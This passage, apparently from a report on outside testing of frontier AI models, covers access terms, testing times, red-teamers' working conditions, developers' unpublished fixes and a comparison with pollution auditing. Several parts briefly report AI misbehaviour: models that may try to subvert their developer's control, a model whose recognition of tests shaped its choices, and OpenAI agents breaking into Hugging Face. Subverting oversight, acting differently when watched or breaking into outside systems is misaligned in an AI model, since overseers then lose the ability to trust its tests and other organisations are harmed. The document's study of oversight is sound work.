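OpenAI is right that the field has no settled standard, but the Forum had published detailed proposals two months before the pilots began. The company has a better case for limiting access to Slack, which is likely to contain trade secrets and private matters unrelated to safety. Giving assessors access to the channels that safety and monitoring staff use would answer much of the criticism at a lower risk. The approved list is harder to defend, because an employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely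 to approach an assessor who must involve the company before the two can talk properly.

In September, Apollo Research called employee-equivalent access necessary for meaningful outside testing. It went ahead with a pilot with OpenAI even though it had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). By early December, the two companies were arguing in public about the pilot's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training".

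In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, judging in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

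Chen's reference to "initial" access leaves room for OpenAI to offer more later. But OpenAI's announcement promised a lot for the first stage alone, including several models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and behaviour the monitors had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI has cut the first stage sharply. Apollo has enough time, since six people working for four months can put in roughly 500 days of work. But they could spend all of it on one part of one model's training and still be unable to say whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control.

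The dispute suggests that OpenAI held most of the power even after agreeing to the pilot. Apollo had committed to sending staff, while OpenAI could still decide what the general wording about access meant in practice. Apollo's main remedy was publicity. Apollo still felt able to complain during the engagement, which a tester worried only about future access would have avoided. Other testers will be less willing to speak up if OpenAI leaves Apollo out of later rounds, and more willing if OpenAI widens Apollo's access.

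### Anthropic and other developers

The terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR look stronger, since the company reportedly cannot veto what METR publishes. In November METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly. According to NPR, the finding raised fears that leading companies were close to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously, and some people called for new regulation.

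Anthropic presumably didn't welcome those calls. But the finding also suggested that its models were very good at research, which may impress customers and investors. A report that Anthropic had misled the public about its monitoring would be a harder test of the promise not to interfere.

Anthropic and METR worked together before any company-wide pledge. METR notes that an Anthropic employee started an earlier red-teaming exercise inside the company, and that METR first discussed some of the exercise's findings in the spring report. An engagement that starts with one willing employee can be very productive, but it may end if that person leaves.

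Anthropic's agreement with Accenture would not meet the Forum's first condition, because Accenture is also a major customer. A single developer can therefore have one evaluator with strong publication rights and another with a serious conflict of interest.

Google and Meta accepted the terms of METR's spring pilot. The Forum's letter also cites public calls for embedded evaluators by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. These statements are a start, but OpenAI's pilots show that a contract can offer much less than was promised.

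### Government testers and the EU Code

Government testers also depend largely on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes OpenAI as one of the first companies to make voluntary agreements with such bodies. The 2026 US framework for testing models before release is also voluntary.

The government has more power over developers than the word "voluntary" implies. It didn't need a testing agreement to impose the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that refuses CAISI must consider what other agencies might do, whereas one that refuses METR or Transluce mainly risks bad publicity. Government testers therefore probably get better access than their formal rights alone would give them.

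Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also presented its embedded pilots as fulfilling its promises to the government under an agreement called the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's September pledge. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilots do fulfill those promises, which would mean that the commitment to the government was weaker than what Altman had promised the public.

The EU has gone further in making outside evaluation part of its rules. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is optional, but developers that sign it can use it to show they are meeting their legal duties. The code's standard for most evaluations is "appropriate" access for at least 20 working days, much more than some testers have had. AISI, for instance, spent only three days on Claude Opus 4.6.

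The Code as published in July 2025 lets developers go without outside evaluators in two cases. They can show that a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or they can look for qualified evaluators and fail to appoint any. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since not every minor update needs a month of outside testing and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, so much depends on how closely regulators check that judgement.

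OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's risk procedures and is meant to meet the baseline requirements of the Code and of California's frontier AI law. A developer can't withdraw from legal requirements like these by reinterpreting a social media post, as it could with the September pledges. But the requirements are still open to interpretation. Twenty days of limited access to one model would satisfy the figure for time, and "appropriate" access could mean anything from a chat window to the model's weights.

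### What the terms leave unknown

Readers can learn from an agreement's terms what a developer could have suppressed, but not what it did suppress. OpenAI has a broad right to request redactions from Transluce. It may use that right heavily, or it may never ask Transluce to remove anything important, in which case the right will have done no harm. Transluce can say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers can't judge this for themselves because they won't see the missing passages.

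Terms that let testers publish freely don't guarantee a frank report. The companies in METR's spring pilot had no right to approve the public version, but METR still avoided comparisons that might have embarrassed them. A contract alone therefore doesn't show how frank a report is, because the developer may never have used its powers and the tester may have held back without being asked.

Records of how the terms worked would be more informative. A tester could list how many redactions the developer requested, the reason for each and how many the tester accepted, without revealing secrets. OpenAI's board committee could check such a list for Transluce's pilot, because it will be able to compare the unredacted findings with the public report. Transluce has promised to publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined. The six-week pilot ends in January 2027.

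## Interviews and testimony from people who do the work

People involved in red-teaming can describe things a contract doesn't record, such as how often the model went offline during a test or whether a tester softened a sentence to avoid an argument. Systematic research on these people is scarce and deals more with the distress of handling harmful material than with pressure from developers. Individual accounts contain more about that pressure but are harder to check.

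### Surveys and interviews

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied people who moderate online content, label data or red-team AI systems. Between June and August 2023, they surveyed 67 workers anonymously and interviewed 22. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red-teaming, and most of those also did other content work. The researchers chose not to ask who employed them, so some of the red-teamers may never have tested a frontier model.

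The red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. But red-teamers have to produce the content as well as look at it. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there, then shared it with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better someone was at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about it. Another interviewee liked working from a prepared list of prompts because the ideas were not their own. That may protect the tester, but known attacks are also the easiest test for a weak defence to pass.

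On average, the 67 workers reported moderate distress and rated their sleep between fair and good. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Workers with longer unbroken stretches of exposure tended to sleep worse, with a correlation of 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. A single survey can't show which caused which, and most respondents were moderators.

Everyone surveyed had access to professional support such as therapy. Five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 43 of the other 58 workers. Zhang and colleagues think one reason red-teamers use support less is that the role is so new. That could be right, but even if red-teamers were as likely as the others to use support, there would be about an 18% chance that five or fewer of the nine had used it.

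Anthropic got more cheerful answers in 2022, when it surveyed paid workers who reviewed its red-teaming conversations. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that participants generally enjoyed the task, and one called it "so fun". These workers were reading attacks that other people had written. Anthropic had also picked them because it knew them better than its other crowdworkers, and they were answering the company that paid them, so I would expect few complaints.

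In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) look more closely at power inside organisations. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, contractors and five university researchers. They recruited the participants through social networks and referrals. Only two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

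One contractor's team got a model to write false reports of a weather disaster. Managers first thought the reports might work as social media promotion, but later ordered the team to stop attacking. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said, meaning the defenders. This is one person's account, but it describes a simple case of capture, in which managers ended a test because it was succeeding.

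Other constraints were more mundane. At a large social media company, four people each watched for their own list of keywords and discussed only those lists. Testing often started just before release, too late to change much. Several interviewees both attacked systems and proposed the fixes, which Microsoft's red team avoids doing. Interviewees gave vague and varied answers when asked whom they were protecting. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available at the time. Newer automated attackers such as GPT-Red may have made that judgement out of date.

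Ren and colleagues also argue that the work falls disproportionately on marginalised people and gets little organisational support. Their sample is too small and narrow to show how common any of this is at companies that build frontier models.

Pay gets less attention than distress. Some workers in the *AURA* study complained that employers measured their productivity by hours or the volume of content reviewed, and wanted the severity of the material to count too. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) identifies insecure employment as a risk to red-teamers' mental health. It recommends more secure employment and "de-roling", a deliberate routine for stepping out of the attacker's role after a session. These recommendations are based on comparisons with other professions, so they still need testing on red-teamers.

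Two other well-known works call for research. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), an essay by Gray and Suh with Tarleton Gillespie and Ryland Shaw, argues that computer scientists and social scientists should study the work together before the industry repeats its recent mistakes. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), by Zhang, Milton and colleagues, proposes a workshop on the subject. Its co-authors include Lama Ahmad of OpenAI and several Microsoft employees, so developers have helped to set the research agenda.

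### Working with developers day to day

Testers' accounts mostly concern time and access. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days to study a model, down from weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said deadlines were short and connections limited because companies share their private models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. His explanation is very close to the theory that testers hold back to protect future access, but he was describing the pressure in general and gave no example of a tester softening a finding.

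External testers also face mundane difficulties. In a 2024 online discussion, a person who appears to have worked on METR's side of an early engagement with Anthropic recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models at the time, and that keeping the model online for METR with proper access controls was a struggle. The person added that both organisations were growing fast and kept changing their points of contact. Such problems can arise without bad faith, but they can take as much time from a tester with a fixed deadline as deliberate obstruction would.

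Anthropic has said that it had to provide significant scientific and engineering support to work with METR. The person in the discussion thought that sharing a model should be easy once the systems were in place. Both could be right, since sharing may take a lot of work while a company is rebuilding its systems but little afterwards. The same person proposed that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. This would deal with late checkpoints, because METR's access would begin when employees started using the model, but it would not address publication.

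Another participant in the discussion reported hearing from someone at a leading company that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company's staff were far better at drawing out a model's abilities. This is anonymous and second-hand, but plausible, because employees work with the model for months and know which tools suit it. If it's true, the company has good reason to teach outsiders its elicitation methods rather than keep them out, since they can still find what employees have stopped noticing.

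Money also causes disagreements. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would exploit serious unpublished flaws. Buying one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. That would save money but put real systems at risk, as several tests accidentally did in the summer of 2026.

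Arguments over severity are harder to judge from testimony. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say developers play down reports, and Anthropic said of the Amazon jailbreak that other models could give the same help. Readers need the evidence behind a finding to tell whether a tester has overrated an attack after spending days on it or a company has underrated it because it has to pay for the repair.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

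At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. OpenAI said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

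The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and separate posts on social media. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was part of the job, and Korbak tried to follow the policies of the time |
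| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Balesni never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept managers informed |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked; Wang opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information for a news article about OpenAI's Astra model. They say OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent.

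OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused all three of more than one violation and said the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording implies that some of the mishandling did involve that work, although Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR.

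The public doesn't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, who received it or which written rule they broke. Korbak says that OpenAI gave its reasons only verbally. METR declined to comment. Balesni accepts that documents went to outsiders with the sensitive details removed, so part of the dispute may be about what counted as sensitive. The three may have broken OpenAI's rules, and those rules may also have been unclear, but neither side has published enough to settle the dispute.

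The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside testers less access. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. In November it named METR one of its four embedded assessors. NPR reported that the pilots appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

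The effect on remaining employees could matter more. In their letter, the researchers describe former colleagues as afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this, saying it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. During the Hugging Face investigation, outsiders relied on OpenAI's staff to explain records and supply missing data. Employees who think they could be fired for helping testers will say less, and testers will then find fewer faults even if their contract hasn't changed. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an assessor, which the researchers requested in their letter, would reduce that fear and also protect OpenAI's secrets.

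Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed.

### Moving between developers and testers

The same letter contains some of the most specific public evidence on how people move between OpenAI and the organisations that test its models. Balesni, Wang and Korbak had all worked for such organisations before joining or returning to OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 and later joined OpenAI. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, was at the UK AI Security Institute by the time of the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*,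 and then joined OpenAI.

Three careers can't show how common such moves are, especially since these became public because of a dismissal. Nobody seems to have published how many testers leave for developers each year, or how soon they leave after evaluating their future employer. Testing organisations could publish those figures without naming anyone.

The cases do show why the moves are hard to judge. A former tester inside a company knows what outside evaluators need and may argue for giving it to them, as these three did. But the prospect of such a job can make a tester go easier on the company beforehand. A cooling-off period can reduce this pressure, but it also delays the benefit of having former testers inside.

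### Testing without an invitation

Many people who find faults in models have no agreement with the developer. A company's terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so its systems may suspend an honest researcher's account as they would an attacker's. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research, and a technical one, in which they would promise not to suspend the accounts used for it.

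Researchers need both a promise that the developer won't sue them and an assurance that it won't close their accounts. With only one, they could still lose access halfway through a study or face a legal threat over the results. Longpre and colleagues didn't think developers' own access programmes were an adequate substitute for these protections, partly because a company that chooses the researchers can leave out its critics.

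The main difficulty is telling research from misuse. Someone caught seeking help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and a developer can't wait for a harmful result before acting. Having a university or another independent body vouch for researchers would help, though it would favour people with institutional connections over talented amateurs. Quick appeals against suspensions would be open to everyone, but the suspensions would still interrupt the work.

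Developers have since partly adopted this proposal through bounties. Anthropic's contests gave hundreds of people permission to attack its filters and paid for successful reports. But the company chose the target, the questions and what counted as success. A researcher who wants to test something else, such as whether a model deceives its users, gets no protection from a bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* still listed lost access and legal threats among researchers' risks in 2026, so the proposal has not yet become general practice.

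### Confidentiality, self-selection and interest

Confidentiality agreements keep details out of testimony, often the ones needed to check it. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that such agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details. A reader could take that as proof of their complaint or as a sign that they had little to report. The letter from the three dismissed researchers poses a similar problem because it describes their conduct in general terms and doesn't reproduce any of the disputed messages.

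Testers who speak publicly are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 testers have had a serious dispute with a developer. If 30% of those 20 speak publicly, but only 5% of the other 80 do, the public will hear six accounts of disputes and four of ordinary work, and disputes will seem three times as common as they are. Confidentiality and the hope of future access have the opposite effect, because they keep some of the worst disputes quiet. Surveys may also miss workers who found the job unbearable and left before anyone asked them.

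Almost everyone who testifies has something to gain. Dismissed employees want to clear their names, and OpenAI wants to show that it didn't punish them for their views. Outside testers who complain about poor access would benefit from better access. Curi reports that some of them have faced attacks over their ties to effective altruism, which gives them a reason to stress their independence. The research on distress also has ties to the industry. Gray and Suh co-wrote *AURA*, the sociotechnical essay and the workshop proposal, and both work at Microsoft, which employs red-teamers.

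Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. METR, for example, gained little by admitting that its relationships with companies had affected its drafting, and the admission gave its critics something to quote. An anonymous survey of everyone who worked on pre-release tests in a given year, including developers' own staff, would provide better evidence than waiting for such admissions. Developers would first have to agree that answering it would not breach anyone's contract.

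## Counts across many evaluations: time given and faults repaired

Researchers can use public records to check some of what testers say about short deadlines and ignored findings. Several groups have reviewed many system cards and test reports and tallied how long testers had, what they found and how developers responded.

### How long testers get

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing times that developers and testers have published and quotes the source sentences. Chen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and advises readers who need verified figures to consult the originals. Most of the table's rows come from Chen, and the last two come from METR's summaries of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR (2026)) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR (2026)).

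| Model and release | Tester | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access until testing ended |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Working time |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Working time |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | First access to release |
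| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Working time |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Testing period |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Testing period |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing period for two checkpoints |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | Access |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | Access |

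All of these periods are shorter than the 20 working days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU Code. But they only weakly support the claim testers made to Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days where they used to get weeks. METR had about two weeks in both November 2025 and September 2026, longer than it had for GPT-4.5. AISI had the shortest period, but it was doing different work.

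The last column matters because the figures measure different things. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR first had access four weeks before release, but it describes three weeks of work, and OpenAI had only six days to act on the preliminary results. Access can also last longer than the work. CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 that included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Red-teamers had access to GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so work after that date could not affect the launch.

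Testing a model long before launch gives the developer more time to act on the findings, but it can also mean testing an early version. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dates its observations to 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model.

Extra days also help little once a tester has run out of suitable tests. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR would have needed more hard tasks to do so, and these take time to write. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and used its own tests to supplement it. Ten days of access is therefore a poor measure of how much independent evidence METR collected.

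Chen could include only engagements with a published duration, and warns that these may not be typical. All eleven rows involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and seven involve METR, which usually describes its conditions. Even METR sometimes omits the duration, as in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which lists what OpenAI provided but not for how long (METR).

The table leaves out some of the longest engagements, and it may also leave out some of the shortest, which companies might prefer not to disclose. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published companies' answers to a survey about outside testing. Google DeepMind reported giving a tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro between three and five weeks of continuous access, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Both periods are longer than METR's three weeks of work on GPT-5. Neither company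 named its testers, so nobody can ask them to confirm the figures. For Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of outside testing. The missing cases may therefore range from no time to more than a month, so an average of the table would be a poor estimate for the industry.

### The Belfer Center's count of responses

In November 2026 Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of what happens after testers report a fault. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

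A minority of these findings concerned a clear hazard in a particular product. The researchers classed 211 as adverse and relevant to safety, meaning each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of those, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for the company's response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to have documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%.

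The 86% figure describes the public record, so it does not show that developers ignored 86% of what testers told them. Casper and colleagues conclude that, on the available information, there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. If developers had quietly repaired half of the 154 faults, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the study would still have reported 86% without a response.

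A developer could plausibly repair a fault without announcing it. A new version of a model may remove many faults at once, with no list of them. The developer may have found the same fault itself and see no reason to credit anyone else, or it may not want to tell attackers what to try on products that still run the old version. The rule also leaves out repairs that only the tester has described.

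The coders' judgement is a smaller problem. People could reasonably disagree about whether a filter that blocks one jailbreak is a proportionate response to a model that helps with weapons. But the share without a response would fall below half only if the coders had wrongly rejected at least 65 responses out of 154. That many mistakes seems unlikely, so the study's conclusion about public documentation is probably sound.

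Judgement also affected which findings entered the count, because the frameworks used to identify hazards are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Two careful coders could disagree about whether a finding falls under such a framework.

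The timing may have raised the figure a little. By the time the study appeared, companies had had more than three years to respond to findings from early 2023 but less than four months to respond to those from August 2026.

The study also pools evaluators with very different relationships to developers, which is a more serious limit for judging red teams. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes contracted evaluators from independent ones who choose their own targets. A developer may fix a fault that a contracted tester reports before launch and do nothing about an academic paper on a model it is about to retire. The study counts findings from private engagements only if someone publishes them. The 86% therefore cannot be used to estimate how often developers fail to act on what a red team reports.

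Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. The 40 could be an undercount, since officials may use a finding without citing it. The count of binding cases is less likely to be an undercount, because a government that orders a company to do something usually leaves a public record.

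### Telling an ignored finding from a quiet repair

From outside, a finding that the developer ignored looks the same as one it repaired without an announcement. A public log could separate them if it gave, for each finding:

- when the developer received it, and which version of the model had the fault
- whether the developer accepted it, disputed it or chose to live with the risk, with a reason
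- what the developer changed, and which version first included the change
- whether the original tester repeated the test afterwards, and with what result.

The log would not need to reveal how to exploit the fault. It should also record disputes, because a company that investigates a finding and shows it to be wrong has dealt with it properly, even if the company changes nothing. Charnock and colleagues make a similar proposal for embedded assessments, under which the developer would publish a response to the findings and later a follow-up report.

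Without waiting for developers to agree, researchers could draw a random sample of the 154 findings and repeat the original tests on the companies' current models. If 30 out of 40 faults still appeared, the share among all the findings they could retest would probably be between about 60% and 86%. A fault that still appears is strong evidence that the developer did nothing or failed to fix it, while its disappearance is weaker evidence of a repair, since later training may have removed it by accident or the model may have recognised a published test. Some of the older models are no longer available, so the researchers could not check whether the developer repaired those before retiring them.

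### Grades for outside testing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Outside testing falls under "Risk Assessment", where three of the six indicators cover independent review of safety evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties. The other three cover companies' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each got an F. OpenAI had the highest score, partly because it worked with a wide range of outside testers.

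Seven experts each decided how much weight to give the evidence and assigned grades, which the institute averaged. The experts could judge only what companies had disclosed. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and none of the four scored above a D−. Their low grades could reflect little testing, little openness, or both. Z.ai answered the survey and still received an F, so not answering doesn't explain every low grade.

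The details behind the letter grades are more useful than the grades themselves. According to the institute's late-2025 evidence, outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave their analyses and raw data to Google DeepMind, whose own staff rated the severity of the outputs and wrote the reports. Z.ai, which received an F, had a better policy on publication than OpenAI, which ranked highest. Z.ai reported that evaluators could publish without its approval once a model was out, whereas OpenAI required approval for work done before release.

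OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished their safety tests of GPT-5 only after the company had put the model into broad internal use. In July the institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. The grades could not reflect the break-in because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. A reader who looked only at OpenAI's leading position would have missed the institute's warning about internal use.

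Outside tests are still a minority of the evaluations developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them, and classes 68% as internal. The remaining evaluations, about 166, average just over two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and in some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps to evaluate it. Similar outside results in three companies' cards may therefore come from one tester using the same method three times. The paper covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some tests and financial ties.

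### How well the reports support their claims

A developer can run a good test and still report it so briefly that nobody can check the conclusion. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have disproved the company's conclusion.

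Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined figure suggests. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer. In the harder format that SecureBio recommends, the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. The omission was not concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only later.

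Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports at the time, so the average report was probably worse. McCaslin had helped write the checklist, which came out after the reports. To limit bias, two authors assessed most of the tests separately, and all three discussed disagreements and invited the companies to object. The checklist covers benchmarks but not red-teaming.

Developers still seem reluctant to state what would change their minds. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know how high the results would have needed to be for the model to reach the threshold. Without that figure, a reader who agrees with Anthropic cannot tell whether it based its decision on the tests.

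In the same system card, Anthropic reports signs in the model's internal activity that recognising a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Readers therefore cannot judge how misleading the audit results may be.

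Developers also cite outside testers to support conclusions the testers did not set out to check. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and that external testing produced findings consistent with this. METR, one of the testers, had called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, since an evaluation's results may be consistent with a claim that it did not test thoroughly.

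The Mythos 5.1 card has a similar line about METR. The agreement there is even weaker evidence, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic. If that information was wrong, METR's conclusion could easily have been wrong in the same way. A count of how often outside testers agree with developers should leave out such cases or give them less weight.

### Why a pattern does not show a cause

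One bad engagement might be bad luck, but a series of published testing periods shorter than 20 working days suggests that short periods are normal, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting them doesn't show whether testers would find more faults with more time, or whether developers would repair more if they had to respond in public.

Developers don't assign testing time at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives testers 20 days with each major new model and 5 days with each minor update, and that the testers find six faults in a typical major model and two in a typical update. A researcher who compared the two groups would see three times as many findings with the longer period. But if the testers found all six faults in the first five days, the other 15 days added no findings, and the counts differed because the major models had more faults.

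The Belfer figures have the same problem. The 25 findings with a documented response may have been easier to fix, more embarrassing or more dangerous than the other 154, and the companies that responded may have had more staff to do it. Casper and colleagues suggest that formal duties to respond and follow up could make companies more consistent. The proposal is sensible, but it rests on their comparison with other industries, because the count includes no AI companies that had such duties.

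Publishing these counts could also change what they measure, because a company that wanted a better score could start crediting testers for repairs it would have made anyway. The public would learn more, which is worthwhile, but models would be no safer.

To find out whether testing time matters, a developer could randomly assign several similar updates to either 10 or 20 days of outside testing and compare what the testers found.

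## Evidence from auditing in other industries

The experiment with pollution auditors in India is the best evidence on whether the way testers are chosen and paid affects what they report. Credit rating and financial auditing have much longer histories, but evidence from them is harder to interpret because rules often changed for everyone at once.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in India, ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

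Some auditors were apparently reporting measurements they had never taken, although the audit system had good safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

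Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. About half, picked at random, came under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
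- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
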